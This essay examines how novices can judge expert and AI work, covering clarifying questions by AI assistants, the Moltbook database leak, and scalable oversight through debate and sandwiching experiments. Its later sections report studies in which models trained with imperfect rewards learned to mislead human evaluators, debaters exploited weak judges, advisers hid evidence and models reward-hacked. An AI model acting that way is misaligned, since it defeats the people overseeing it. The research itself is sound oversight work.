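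Payment by result would also have helped the buyers in the laboratory. Suppose a customer pays 8 only if the car runs. A seller facing a serious problem then earns 2 by doing the large repair and loses 2 by doing the small one, so she does the large one, as she would if she were liable. But if the customer can't tell a proper repair from a bad one, he pays 8 either way, so the seller does the small repair every time and earns 6.

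A client can sometimes uncover such faults by offering a second reward for finding them. Companies such as Intel pay people who report security holes. If the uncle promised $500 to anyone who could show him a customer record without using a password, a successful claimant would let him see the fault for himself. If nobody claimed the money, he would learn less, since perhaps nobody had tried. He would also have to know beforehand that his records might be exposed.

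### Choosing between two experts

The uncle might instead ask a second programmer to look at the first one's work, but if they disagree, he has to decide whom to believe. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman suggested that a novice in this situation can consider the experts' arguments, whether other experts agree, what qualified people say about the experts' competence, the experts' interests or biases, and how often they have been right before.

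The uncle can't judge most of the technical arguments, but he can notice whether one programmer answers the other's objections or keeps avoiding them. Goldman thought this gives a novice some evidence, though a quick and confident speaker may just be good at debating.

Further opinions help only if they are at least partly independent. If ten programmers all learned a method from the same teacher and accept whatever he says, their agreement adds no evidence beyond his opinion. Suppose each reviewer has a 70% chance of spotting a given fault. Two who work independently will both miss it 9% of the time, but if the second just approves the first one's report, they will miss it 30% of the time.

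A novice can often find out what an expert stands to gain without any technical knowledge. Dulleck and colleagues cite research showing that in Japan, where many doctors sell the drugs they prescribe, the profit on a drug influences how often they prescribe it. A second programmer who hopes to take over the uncle's app has a similar reason to find fault with it. The uncle could pay the programmer a fixed fee for the review and tell him beforehand that someone else will do any repairs.

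Goldman used track records to help explain how a novice can recognise expertise at all. Someone who knows no astronomy can't check an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse in advance, but can see on the day whether it was right. Track records work much less well for hidden faults. The programmer's former clients can tell the uncle whether he delivered on time and whether their apps are fast. But they probably don't know whether strangers can read their records, so a careless programmer may have excellent references.

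### When polish costs nothing

Many clients judge by appearances, such as a well-written proposal or a neat set of screens. These used to be some indication of quality, because a programmer who wrote a proposal carefully was more likely to build the app carefully. Now anyone can produce them with little effort by using a language model.

Cunningham's *LLM verification* (2025) describes the effect with a simple model. Buyers care about quality, *q*, but see only the sum of quality and polish, *q* + *p*. The sum is a good guide to quality as long as better work tends to be more polished. When language models let everyone polish their work highly, Cunningham expects the sum to become less informative and buyers to rely more on reputation.

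This conclusion also depends on the assumption that buyers see the sum of quality and polish with some error. If they saw it exactly and everyone had the same polish, they could subtract the polish and know the quality perfectly. Suppose that the error varies as much as quality does, and that polish used to rise one for one with quality. Buyers used to see 2*q* plus the error, and what they saw accounted for 80% of the differences in quality. Once everyone has the same polish, buyers see *q* plus a constant and the error, and what they see accounts for only 50%.

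Cunningham quotes Ryan Briggs's prediction that readers will pay more attention to researchers' reputations because they can't read everything, and that junior researchers will suffer most. New programmers without former clients could face the same problem. The uncle would then have to rely on references, which reveal little about hidden faults.

But language models could also make work easier to check, which in Cunningham's model reduces the need for reputation because buyers can observe quality directly. He thinks language models may prove better at reviewing work than at producing it, and he predicts that people will attach checklists to their documents showing which claims several language models have verified. These are forecasts, and he calls his models "very hasty".

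He also notes that checking whether code passes a particular test takes little work, while checking whether it meets a whole specification takes a lot. If someone asked it to, a model could try to open the Hendersons' record without a password in a few minutes. But a programmer who writes his own checklist can fill it with tests that his app passes, just as the official air conditioner rating gave most weight to days when one hose was nearly as good as two.

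## Whether AI assistants find out what novices need

Wentworth's uncle can now describe the customer list he wants to an AI assistant and have an app that runs the same afternoon, without hiring a programmer. But then nobody interviews him about what he needs unless the assistant does. It could ask whether any customers have two tanks, or whether phones work at every site. In tests, assistants have often skipped such questions and started the task immediately.

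### Why assistants answer at once

Companies train AI assistants partly on people's ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's replies, usually for a single turn of the conversation, and training makes the kinds of reply they prefer more likely. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) argue in *CollabLLM* that judging single turns rewards assistants for answering rather than asking questions.

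Suppose the uncle asks for an app with a daily list of jobs. One possible reply is a finished app that sorts the jobs by appointment time, and another is a question about who will use the list. A rater who sees only these two replies might give the app 7 out of 10 and the question 4, because the question hasn't produced anything yet. If the app leads to a long argument and a result worth 5, while the question leads to a result worth 9, the ratings have trained the model to do the wrong thing. (These scores are invented.)

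Wu and colleagues changed what the training rewards. For each possible reply, a second language model plays the user and continues the conversation for a few more exchanges. The system then scores the whole conversation, and the reply's reward is the average score over several such continuations. The score has three parts:

(match between the final result and a reference answer) − (a penalty for length) + (a rating for interactivity).

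The length penalty discourages conversations that make the user read and write a lot. Another language model supplies the rating for interactivity.

In one example, a user wanted a program that splits a text file into words. The ordinary model wrote one immediately, but its program also converted everything to lower case and removed punctuation and common words, which the user hadn't requested. The retrained model asked about such choices first. The immediate program scored higher on a reward for the helpfulness of a single reply. Both replies scored zero on a reward for correctness alone, since the program was wrong and the question wasn't a program. Only the reward that accounted for later turns gave the question a much higher score.

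Wu and colleagues started from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024, and tested several retrained versions on simulated users. The table gives the results for one of these versions.

| | Original model | Original model, told to ask questions | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding problems solved | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Mathematics problems solved | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
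| Similarity of a document to the one the user had in mind (0 to 100) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |

The paper's headline figure is an 18.5% improvement in task performance, but that is a relative gain on low scores. The retrained model scored two to four points higher than a model that was told to ask questions.

The retraining also made the model ask for clarification when it didn't need to. On a separate set of questions, the retrained model asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, compared with 15% for GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model. But it failed to answer directly on 28% of the clear ones, compared with 4% for GPT-4o.

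Wu and colleagues then had 201 people write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of three assistants. Those who used the retrained model were 17.6% more satisfied than those who used the original and finished 10.4% sooner. One participant praised the retrained model for "making you think of things you never thought of". Another complained that the original agreed with nearly everything. People can judge their own blog posts fairly well, so these ratings are better evidence of quality than ratings of an app with a hidden fault would be.

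The reference answer limits what this kind of training can teach. The simulated user has a definite goal from the start, so training rewards a model for finding requirements that already exist. If the reference app didn't restrict who could read the customer records, a question about access would earn no reward for correctness and would lengthen the conversation.

Later work has tried to reward useful questions instead of more questions. *Asking What Matters* (2026) measured how much different kinds of missing information affect success on programming tasks, then used the results to train a model to ask for information that matters and that the user can provide. The trained model did about as well as GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions. An interviewer with only an hour should choose questions in much the same way, though the training counts completed programming tasks rather than the client's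 losses.

### Guessing at what the client left out

An assistant that answers at once can still succeed if it correctly guesses what the user left out. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, found that language models met unstated requirements 41.1% of the time. If the uncle left out three requirements and the assistant independently had that chance of meeting each one, it would meet all three only about 7% of the time.

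Good guesses about unstated requirements could also be lost when developers changed the model or reworded the prompt. After such changes, incomplete prompts were twice as likely as complete ones to start giving worse results. If the uncle regenerated his app with a newer model, he could lose a field for second tanks that he had never had to ask for. Yang and colleagues add that stating every requirement does not reliably solve the problem, because models fail to follow some instructions and requirements can conflict.

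A client who notices a bad guess can correct it in the next message. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested how well that works. They took 600 complete instructions for tasks such as writing code, querying a database and solving arithmetic problems, and split each into pieces. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per message. In one problem, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. If the user mentions the melting last, a model that has already answered "three hours" has to change its answer to five.

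All 15 models did worse when they received the instruction in pieces over several messages than when they received it complete, with an average drop of 39%. They included GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of early 2025. The wording of the pieces caused little of the drop, because models that received all the pieces in one message scored 95% as well as with the original instruction.

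Laban and colleagues ran every conversation ten times to see whether the models had become less able or less consistent. Scores in the best runs fell by 16%, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. The models tended to propose a full solution too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and keep building on that attempt even after the user contradicted it. Two models that reason at length before replying did no better. Their replies were longer, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

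The results suggest that once a client like the uncle has found out what he wants through a long exchange, he would probably do better to write it all down and start a new conversation with it. GPT-4o's average score rose from 59 to 77 when the simulated user restated everything in a final message, but it scored 91 when it received the same information in a single message at the start.

Newer models still seem to do worse as a conversation goes on. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) tested models on real patients' questions and follow-up questions. Every model got worse, and GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the opening question to 59.0 later. But follow-up questions may be harder, and the test had no comparison in which the model got all the information in one message.

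### Asking before writing code

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gave models the missing information only if they asked for it, whereas the snowball test eventually gave it to them either way. The researchers took 500 reports of real software problems, had GPT-4o shorten them until important details were missing, and gave them to AI systems that edit code. Another copy of GPT-4o had the full report and played the user.

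Without encouragement, most of the models rarely asked questions. The researchers then mixed shortened reports with complete ones and varied how strongly the instructions encouraged questions. The table shows the results for three of the six models.

| Model | Instructions | Asked nothing when details were missing | Asked when nothing was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Mention that it may ask | 44% | 8% |
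| Claude Sonnet 4 | Stress that asking is critical | 18% | 3% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | Mention that it may ask | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | Stress that asking is critical | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Mention that it may ask | 57% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Stress that asking is critical | 6% | 93% |

Strong encouragement to ask questions made Claude Sonnet 4 more discriminating about when to ask, but Llama asked almost every time. Qwen 3 Coder, which is about as good as Claude Sonnet 4 at fixing code, never asked.

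When the researchers required the models to ask questions, all of them solved more problems. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its score on the complete reports, and Llama reached 54%. The better questioners read the existing code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there. Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen got nearly the same amount of information, but Claude Sonnet 4 asked about four questions per problem and Qwen asked about six. DeepSeek-V2 often asked about details of the code that a user wouldn't know.

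That last fault would matter more for the uncle than it did in the experiment, where the simulated user was working from a programmer's own report and knew which files needed changing. The uncle can say who should see his customers' gate codes, but not how the server should check that.

*UserBench* (2025) is closer to an ordinary client's situation. A simulated traveller asks for help with a trip but withholds some preferences, hinting at one only when the assistant asks about the right subject or the conversation has stalled for several turns. The best models uncovered fewer than 30% of the preferences by asking. The preferences are fixed in advance, so the test doesn't measure whether an assistant can help someone form a preference.

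### Whether newer models ask more

Some of the models tested in 2026 do ask without much encouragement. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave three models office tasks that lacked some information, along with a tool for asking the user questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 of its 100 sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 of 100 and Gemini 3 Flash in none of 100. Gulati and colleagues say GPT-5.2 asked too much, because in some tasks the missing information did no harm and a model could be right not to ask.

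The researchers were more concerned that the models asked their questions late. GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through the work on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked halfway through. To measure the effect of the delay, they switched off the tool for asking questions and supplied the missing information themselves at fixed points in the work. The table shows the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded on short tasks that involve using software tools.

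| When the model got the missing information | Missing goal | Missing input |
|---|---|---|
| In the original request | 80% | 57% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

A request has a missing goal if it doesn't make clear what to produce, and a missing input if it doesn't say which data to use. Learning the goal near the start helped almost as much as having it in the request, but most of the benefit was gone 30% of the way through. The benefit of learning about inputs shrank more slowly, though it was only three percentage points by the halfway point. These figures come from small numbers of tasks, so the exact percentages could easily change.

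By contrast, telling the model about a rule the result must follow could still help late in the task. On a set of code-repair tasks, supplying a missing rule 90% of the way through raised the success rate from 56% to 68%. This suggests that the assistant could still account for the uncle's disposal records if somebody mentions them before the app is finished. But if it has misunderstood whether he wants an app for drivers or for the office, a question halfway through will probably come too late.

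Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, first studied what people leave out when they question AI systems that search the web and write long reports. Over two weeks, three junior researchers used one of these systems and often rewrote their questions after seeing an answer. In 176 of 203 cases, the final question contained information missing from the first. Of these first questions, 45% lacked limits such as a period or a place, 37% lacked the right technical term, and 33% lacked a preference about the answer. Technical terms are the hardest for a novice to supply, since he may not know they exist.

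Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of information from questions in three standard tests and gave them to three systems, one of which used GPT-5.4. The systems' reports met the original needs less well, especially when the limits or technical terms were missing. The systems usually gave no sign that the question was incomplete. When they recognised a gap, they most often stated an assumption and carried on. Reports with a stated assumption often lost more quality than those without one, perhaps because the systems stated assumptions mainly when the question was very unclear.

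The citations were about as accurate as before. A client who checked each claim against its source would find no new reason to doubt the report, even if it answered a different question from the one he had in mind.

The older finding that leading models hardly ever ask unless told to is therefore only partly true now. Some do ask without being told, but this depends heavily on the model, and models often ask late or guess instead. Newer models have come out since these tests and may behave differently.

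### Real people and medical advice

Nearly all of these experiments used a language model in place of the client. A trial with real people suggests that this makes assistants look better than they are.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, reports the British trial of chatbots for medical advice. Between August and October 2024, 1,298 adults each read one or two of ten medical cases and imagined being the patient. They had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some talked to GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the rest used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge.

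Given the full text of the cases, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. People without a chatbot chose the right action about as often as those with one, and named a relevant condition more often.

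The models would have named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases if they had seen the full text. In the transcripts of the actual conversations, they named one in about 69%, and participants included one in their final answers in fewer than 35%. More information was therefore lost after the models gave a relevant answer than before.

Part of the earlier loss came from what people told the model. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the first message contained only part of the information the model needed, and the person mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. Some people asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which invited a narrow answer. Doctors interview patients because patients may not know which symptoms are important, and Bean and colleagues think AI medical assistants will have to do the same.

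The models also made mistakes. When two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, the model told one to get emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Even when the models suggested the right condition, participants often had to pick it out from wrong ones. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of the suggestions were right. The participants' final lists were right 39% of the time, only slightly better than the models' suggestions overall. Participants also needed help deciding which suggestion fitted, which better questions would not have provided. Someone choosing between two designs for an app could have the same difficulty.

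The researchers repeated the experiment with language models playing the patients. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than the real people, and they did well on different cases. A simulated client usually gives a clear answer when an assistant asks the right question, and it doesn't get bored or misread the reply. The experiments with simulated users may therefore show fairly well whether a model asks questions, but they probably overstate how much a real client would gain.

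The models in the trial are now old, and newer ones might give clearer advice or ask about symptoms the user left out. But the trial's models could already name a relevant condition nearly every time, so more medical knowledge alone is unlikely to close the gap.

### Assistants that conduct the whole interview

An assistant told only to help may reasonably start the task right away, but some researchers have told assistants to interview the user first. In an early experiment known as GATE, Li and colleagues (2023) had a language model question people about what they wanted to read, a moral question, and what counts as a valid email address. The model then used their answers to predict their decisions in new cases. The interviews were often more informative than instructions the people had written themselves, and people said the questions raised considerations they had not thought of. This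 is some evidence that an assistant's questions can help people whose preferences are unformed.

Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang (2025) built a chatbot called LLMREI to do the job of a requirements analyst, and tested it in 33 simulated interviews. They found that it drew out a large share of the requirements, made about as many common interviewing mistakes as human interviewers, and adapted its questions to earlier answers. Human novices are a fairly low standard, as the students in Madrid showed. The chatbot's main advantage may be that it could interview the uncle, the office manager and every driver separately at almost no extra cost.

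But someone has to tell the assistant to interview the client. A company can build that instruction into its product, while a client who asks a general assistant for an app would have to know that he needs an interview.

### A website whose owner wrote no code

Moltbook is a discussion site where AI agents post and comment on one another's posts while their human owners watch. Matt Schlicht launched it in January 2026 and said publicly that he hadn't written any of its code. He said that he had supplied a vision for the technical architecture and AI had made it a reality.

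Within days, researchers at the security company Wiz found that they could read and change the site's whole database. It contained private messages between agents, some 35,000 email addresses, and about 1.5 million tokens, which are secret codes that would have let anyone log in and post as any agent on the site. The news site 404 Media reported that another researcher had found the same problem independently. Wiz told Schlicht, who fixed it within hours with the company's help.

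Moltbook kept its data in a database hosted by Supabase. Websites that use Supabase commonly send each visitor's browser a key to the database, which is safe if the builder has also set rules about which records each visitor may read or change. Moltbook's pages contained the key, but its database didn't have those rules. The site worked normally without them, so using it would not have revealed the fault.

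Schlicht's remark doesn't show what he asked the assistant to do about privacy, or whether the assistant warned him. He works in technology, so he probably knew more than the uncle would, but like the uncle, he was relying on code he had not written.

The assistant could have raised the subject by asking who should be able to read the agents' private messages, a question almost anyone could have answered. Asking whether to turn on "row-level security", the database's name for the missing rules, would have been much less useful to a novice, who might have said no to keep things simple.

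The assistant hardly needed to ask the plain question, though, because nobody running a site wants strangers to log in as its users. A question would have helped more with choices that could go either way, such as whether an owner may read the messages his agent receives. For the tokens, the assistant could have applied the rules without asking, then tested them by trying to read someone else's token using only the key from the website.

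## Experiments with non-expert judges and better-informed advisers

If an AI assistant reports that it tried and failed to open the Hendersons' record without a password, that report is the uncle's only evidence. He could test it by typing the address into his own phone, but most claims about an app are harder to test. Still, people can sometimes check a claim they could never have worked out themselves, by asking questions that only someone who knows the truth can keep answering correctly.

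### Two balls and a colour-blind man

Suppose a colour-blind man has two balls that look identical to him, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. He shows her the balls, one in each hand, then puts them behind his back and decides at random whether to swap them. He brings them out again and asks her whether he swapped them.

If the balls really differ in colour, she can always tell. If they don't, she can only guess, so she has a one in two chance of being right each time. The chance that a bluffer gets through *n* rounds is

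(1/2)ⁿ.

After 20 rounds this chance is about one in a million. The man still can't see the difference and hasn't learned which ball is red, but he has good reason to believe the difference exists, provided that she can't see the swap and neither ball has a scratch.

Computer scientists call a procedure like this an interactive proof. A powerful prover makes a claim, and a weaker verifier questions the prover before deciding whether to accept the claim. The verifier should be very likely to accept a true claim and very unlikely to accept a false one no matter what the prover says.

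The classical theory assumes that the verifier never makes a mistake. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, allow for a human who does. They point out that each extra check guards against false claims but gives a true claim another chance to fail. Suppose the colour-blind man misremembers one swap in twenty and rejects the claim at the first answer he thinks is wrong. An honest friend would pass all 20 rounds only 36% of the time. With 10 rounds, she would pass 60% of the time, and a bluffer would pass about once in a thousand tries.

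The ball test is also unusually good at exposing a bluffer. Zhang and colleagues describe a less reliable test, in which an organiser looks for conflicts in a conference schedule by checking its requirements at random. If the schedule breaks one of a hundred requirements, 20 different checks will miss the conflict 80% of the time. The uncle would have the same trouble if he looked for a fault in his app by trying things at random.

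Someone who knows where the fault is could tell the uncle what to try. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge. If one adviser says that the customer records are private, the other can name the address that opens them, and the uncle need only check that address. Irving and his co-authors argued that debate would favour the truth as long as lying is harder than refuting a lie. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) reports that theorists have used debate's connection with interactive proofs to show that a very limited judge could accurately supervise quite complex tasks this way. These guarantees apply only once training has taught both debaters to argue as well as they can.

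People already do something similar. During Jan Leike's talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023), an audience member described listening to physicists talk about quantum gravity without really understanding them, and learning to get two of them to argue with each other.

### Fischer's objection

Simon Fischer cited interactive proofs to dispute Wentworth's claim that delegation usually goes badly when clients couldn't do the work themselves. He said the claim would even prove that P = NP, which roughly means that answers are never much harder to find than to check. Most researchers believe that P = NP is false. Fischer suggested a weaker claim, that people can't delegate work if they don't know how to verify the result. But he doubted even that, because interactive proofs let people verify things they couldn't check alone.

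Wentworth replied, as described above, that complexity theory starts from a formal statement of the problem. The colour-blind man has such a statement, because he knows he wants to find out whether the balls differ. The uncle could test his programmer in a similar way if he knew to ask whether strangers can read his records. Zhang and colleagues' version has the same limit. The claim stays fixed, it must be definitely true or false, and questions that only ask for clarification don't count as evidence.

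Neither Fischer nor Wentworth was entirely sure of his position. Fischer had proposed using interactive proofs in AI safety, but he left out the alignment problem as a whole because it was too hard to specify. Wentworth was fairly confident that the failure he described was real and common, but less confident in his explanation of it.

### Non-experts with one assistant

*The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Ajeya Cotra, 2021) proposed a way to study this problem with existing AI systems. Researchers would pick a task that a model could do better than non-experts but not as well as experts. The non-experts would try to get good work out of the model without help from the experts, who would judge the result only at the end. Researchers call this sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of the two groups.

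One of Cotra's examples was medical advice. A model has been trained on far more medical research than any doctor has read, along with a lot of nonsense. Cotra asked whether people with no medical training could get it to give only good advice, without asking a doctor or looking anything up. They would have to work out for themselves what good advice looked like, as the uncle has to work out what a good app looks like.

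Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried a simpler version with multiple-choice questions in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. One set came from school, university and professional exams, and most participants lacked the specialist knowledge to answer them. The other set was about short stories of around 5,000 words, which participants had five minutes to read. Each person answered 100 questions with help from an AI chat assistant that often made mistakes, and another 100 without it.

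| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57% | 49% |
| Assistant alone, using the best method tried | 66% | 67% |
| Participants with the assistant | 75% | 77% |
| Combined vote of four participants with the assistant | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

Participants working with the assistant did better than either did alone. They learned to trust its facts more than its long chains of reasoning, and to ask for definitions before asking for an answer. Some asked about each of the four options separately, clearing the conversation each time, to see whether the assistant contradicted itself. On the stories, they asked the assistant for quotations and looked them up.

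But their confidence rose too, from 54% to 80% on the exam questions. Even at the highest confidence the scale allowed, the combined vote was wrong on 19% of the exam questions. Bowman and colleagues also left out one of the five people in each of the two groups, who did too well alone to count as a non-expert. That made sense for the design, but it left results from only eight people.

These participants gained much more from their assistant than people in the British medical trial did from chatbots, even though the assistant was an older model. They had a hundred questions to practise on and saw the correct answer after each one. They also had four possible answers to choose from, whereas someone with a headache has no list of options to ask about in turn.

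### Judges who can't read the story

Bowman's assistant was trying to be helpful, whereas *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tests what happens when an adviser may be arguing for a falsehood. The questions were about science-fiction stories, and each had one right and one wrong answer. Only the advisers could read the story, but they could show the judge short quotations that the software confirmed were genuine.

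The experiment compared debate, in which two advisers argued for opposite answers, with consultancy, in which a single adviser argued for an answer that was wrong half the time and the judge could question that adviser. The advisers and judges were 19 people at New York University, including 12 members of its debating team. Before hearing any arguments, judges nearly always rated the two answers about equally likely. They chose correctly 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter.

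The judges' mistakes had different causes in the two set-ups. In 46% of the mistakes after debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or quotation, which a better debater might have found. In 52% of the mistakes after consultancies, the adviser had kept the relevant evidence from the judge, and a more skilful adviser would presumably be even better at hiding it. But when GPT-4 took the advisers' place, debate and consultancy worked about equally well.

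Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got a better result from AI advisers in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They had language models write several versions of each argument and used the most persuasive. The human judges, who again couldn't read the stories, were right 60% of the time without help, 78% after consultancy and 88% after debate. People who had read the stories could be expected to score at least 89%.

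Khan and colleagues found that a language model judged debates more accurately when the debaters were more persuasive. It became less accurate when advised by more persuasive consultants, who have no opponent and can use the extra skill to defend a wrong answer. In a debate both sides gain the skill, and the side arguing for the right answer seemed to gain more.

Khan and colleagues also let some judges ask the debaters questions after each round. To the researchers' surprise, this made no difference to accuracy. The result may not count against the idea that conversation helps non-experts, because these judges had nothing to tell the debaters about the story, whereas the uncle can tell a programmer about the landlord with six houses.

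Khan and colleagues warn that without the verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was right, and the judge couldn't tell. The uncle can test an app by opening its address, but he has no similar way to check an argument about which database will cause less trouble in five years.

### Whether consultancy is a fair comparison

Kenton and colleagues tested debate on nine sets of questions, including mathematics, science and logic. The judges were language models rather than humans, and most were weaker than the advisers. Debate always beat consultancy. On questions about a text that only the advisers could read, debate also usually beat having the judge answer alone. Judges did best when they could read the text themselves. On the other questions, where the advisers were more capable but had no extra information, debate gave the weaker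 judges little or no advantage over answering alone.

Beating consultancy is not very impressive, because the adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time and a judge who always believed it would be right only 50% of the time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) argues that making a consultant defend an answer it wouldn't otherwise give makes consultancy look worse than it is. A fairer comparison would let the adviser choose which answer to defend.

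Kenton and colleagues also let the adviser choose which answer to argue for. It chose the right one on 88% of the questions about a text and 84% of the questions without one, so a judge who always agreed with it would get the same scores. The judges found the adviser about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. When the adviser faced an opponent, judges caught many more of its wrong answers but also rejected more of its right ones.

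A single adviser that is usually right may therefore be the better choice for someone who just wants an answer, but it is a worse choice for training, because the judge's approval would reward the adviser's mistakes along with its correct answers.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports experiments in which researchers trained language models to answer questions and write programs, and asked people to evaluate the results. When the training used an imperfect reward, the models learned to exploit the evaluators' weaknesses and persuade them that their work was correct even when it was wrong.

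The researchers also tried a perfect reward, which a model earned only by giving the correct answer or writing a program that passed every test. The work became more accurate, but people's approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, the reward did not encourage good explanations, so the explanations were unconvincing and evaluators often said they were unsure. A client who relies on explanations could accept a polished wrong answer or doubt a correct one.

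### Results from 2025 and 2026

Judges in the story experiments begin with no opinion because they have never heard of the characters, but outside a laboratory people often already believe something false about the question. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) studied people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19, who were asked to judge factual claims about it. Both groups were more accurate after debate than after consultancy, with 448 sessions of each. The benefit was larger for people with mainstream views. Consultancy tended to make people more confident whether or not they were right.

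Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on ten scientific and technical subjects that most of the public knows little about. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement, read the arguments and then chose again. One subject was supersonic aircraft. Someone who thinks they never existed will probably also think that American policy in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research, when it actually restricted an existing market. About half the participants started with a false general belief of this kind.

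The advisers were copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. They had no hidden text to quote from, so their advantage was knowing more about the subjects. The table shows the share of correct choices.

| What the judges did | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Heard one adviser | 51% | 49% |
| Read a debate | 41% | 58% |
| Read a debate, then judged a related claim | 51% | 58% |
| Read a debate and voted in groups, with confident votes counting for more | 46% | 65% |

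Only the second and fourth rows show a statistically significant improvement. Even there, the judges were choosing between two statements, so guessing would have got about half right. The people who read a debate about their own claim also started unusually low. If some of their first answers were unlucky guesses, their score would probably have risen somewhat without any debate. With roughly a hundred people in each condition, the nine-point difference between their final score and the final score of people who heard one adviser could easily be due to chance.

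Voting did better, but Carro and colleagues calculated its accuracy from the answers of people who had already taken part in other conditions. In a separate condition, people read a debate and then discussed it with one another. Their accuracy rose from 52% to 63% after the debate, an increase that was not statistically significant, and was about 62% after the discussion. Among people who judged debates alone or before a discussion, 61% of all answers were right, compared with 75% of answers given with a confidence rating of at least 85 out of 100. Only about a quarter of their answers were rated that high.

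The 58% is far below the 88% Khan's judges achieved. Khan's judges had weeks of practice, had passed a selection process and could rely on verified quotations. Carro's participants each judged a single debate, and many started with a false belief. Either difference could explain much of the gap. The uncle would be more like Carro's participants, since he will probably hear two programmers argue about his app only once.

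Carro and colleagues also used language models as judges, with mixed results. Without instructions to hold a particular belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google, fell from 72% to 48%. A client who asks one AI system to judge a debate between two others could therefore get a worse answer than by asking the judge directly.

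Other recent work that Carro and colleagues review has similarly mixed results. One group found that when debaters have no extra information, debate helps only if they are better than the judge at recognising correct answers. Another trained debaters against a weaker AI judge and improved accuracy on mathematical problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. A third found that training through debate led to less reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly) than a standard method of training on an AI system's ratings.

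Zhang and colleagues tried their question-and-check method on hard exam questions, with a second language model replacing the human as verifier. The answers the verifier accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models, but not for others. But the verifier rejected most answers when the researchers told the prover to defend something false. Since no people took part, these simulations don't show how often a human would carry out the checks correctly.

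The evidence for debate is therefore strongest when an adviser can show the judge something the judge can confirm. An opponent then makes it harder for the adviser to hide the important part. There is much less evidence that debate can make up for a judge's lack of knowledge or reasoning ability.

### Judging an answer and finding the question

In all of these debates, the researchers chose the question and the possible answers before the judge arrived. They tested whether a non-expert can recognise a correct answer, but not whether he can find out what to ask for.

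That makes them most relevant to hidden faults. If two advisers argued about whether strangers can read the uncle's records, one of them could show him that strangers can. Debate might also reveal an unknown consequence, because an adviser who opposes the proposed app has a reason to mention that it needs a phone signal. But the uncle would first have to tell him that some of the farms have no signal. Neither adviser could mention the second septic tank without knowing about it. And if the uncle hasn't yet formed a preference, there is no correct answer for them to argue about.

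Some of the studies already described, including the British medical trial and the GATE interviews, start without a list of answers. Cotra's original proposal was also more open-ended than most of the experiments that followed it.

Leike describes another experiment without a fixed list of answers. People looked for flaws in written summaries, and some of them also saw criticisms written by a language model. Those who saw the criticisms found more flaws, though Leike calls the effect fairly subtle. The approach relies on the idea that checking a suggested flaw is easier than finding one. He acknowledges exceptions. For example, signing your name is easier than telling whether a signature is yours.

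Leike recommends a test that needs no expert to supply the right answer. Researchers take a real piece of work and make a second version with a deliberate flaw. They then show each evaluator one version at random, with or without help, and see who finds the flaw. He considers this more widely usable than sandwiching, which works only where there are experts to trust.

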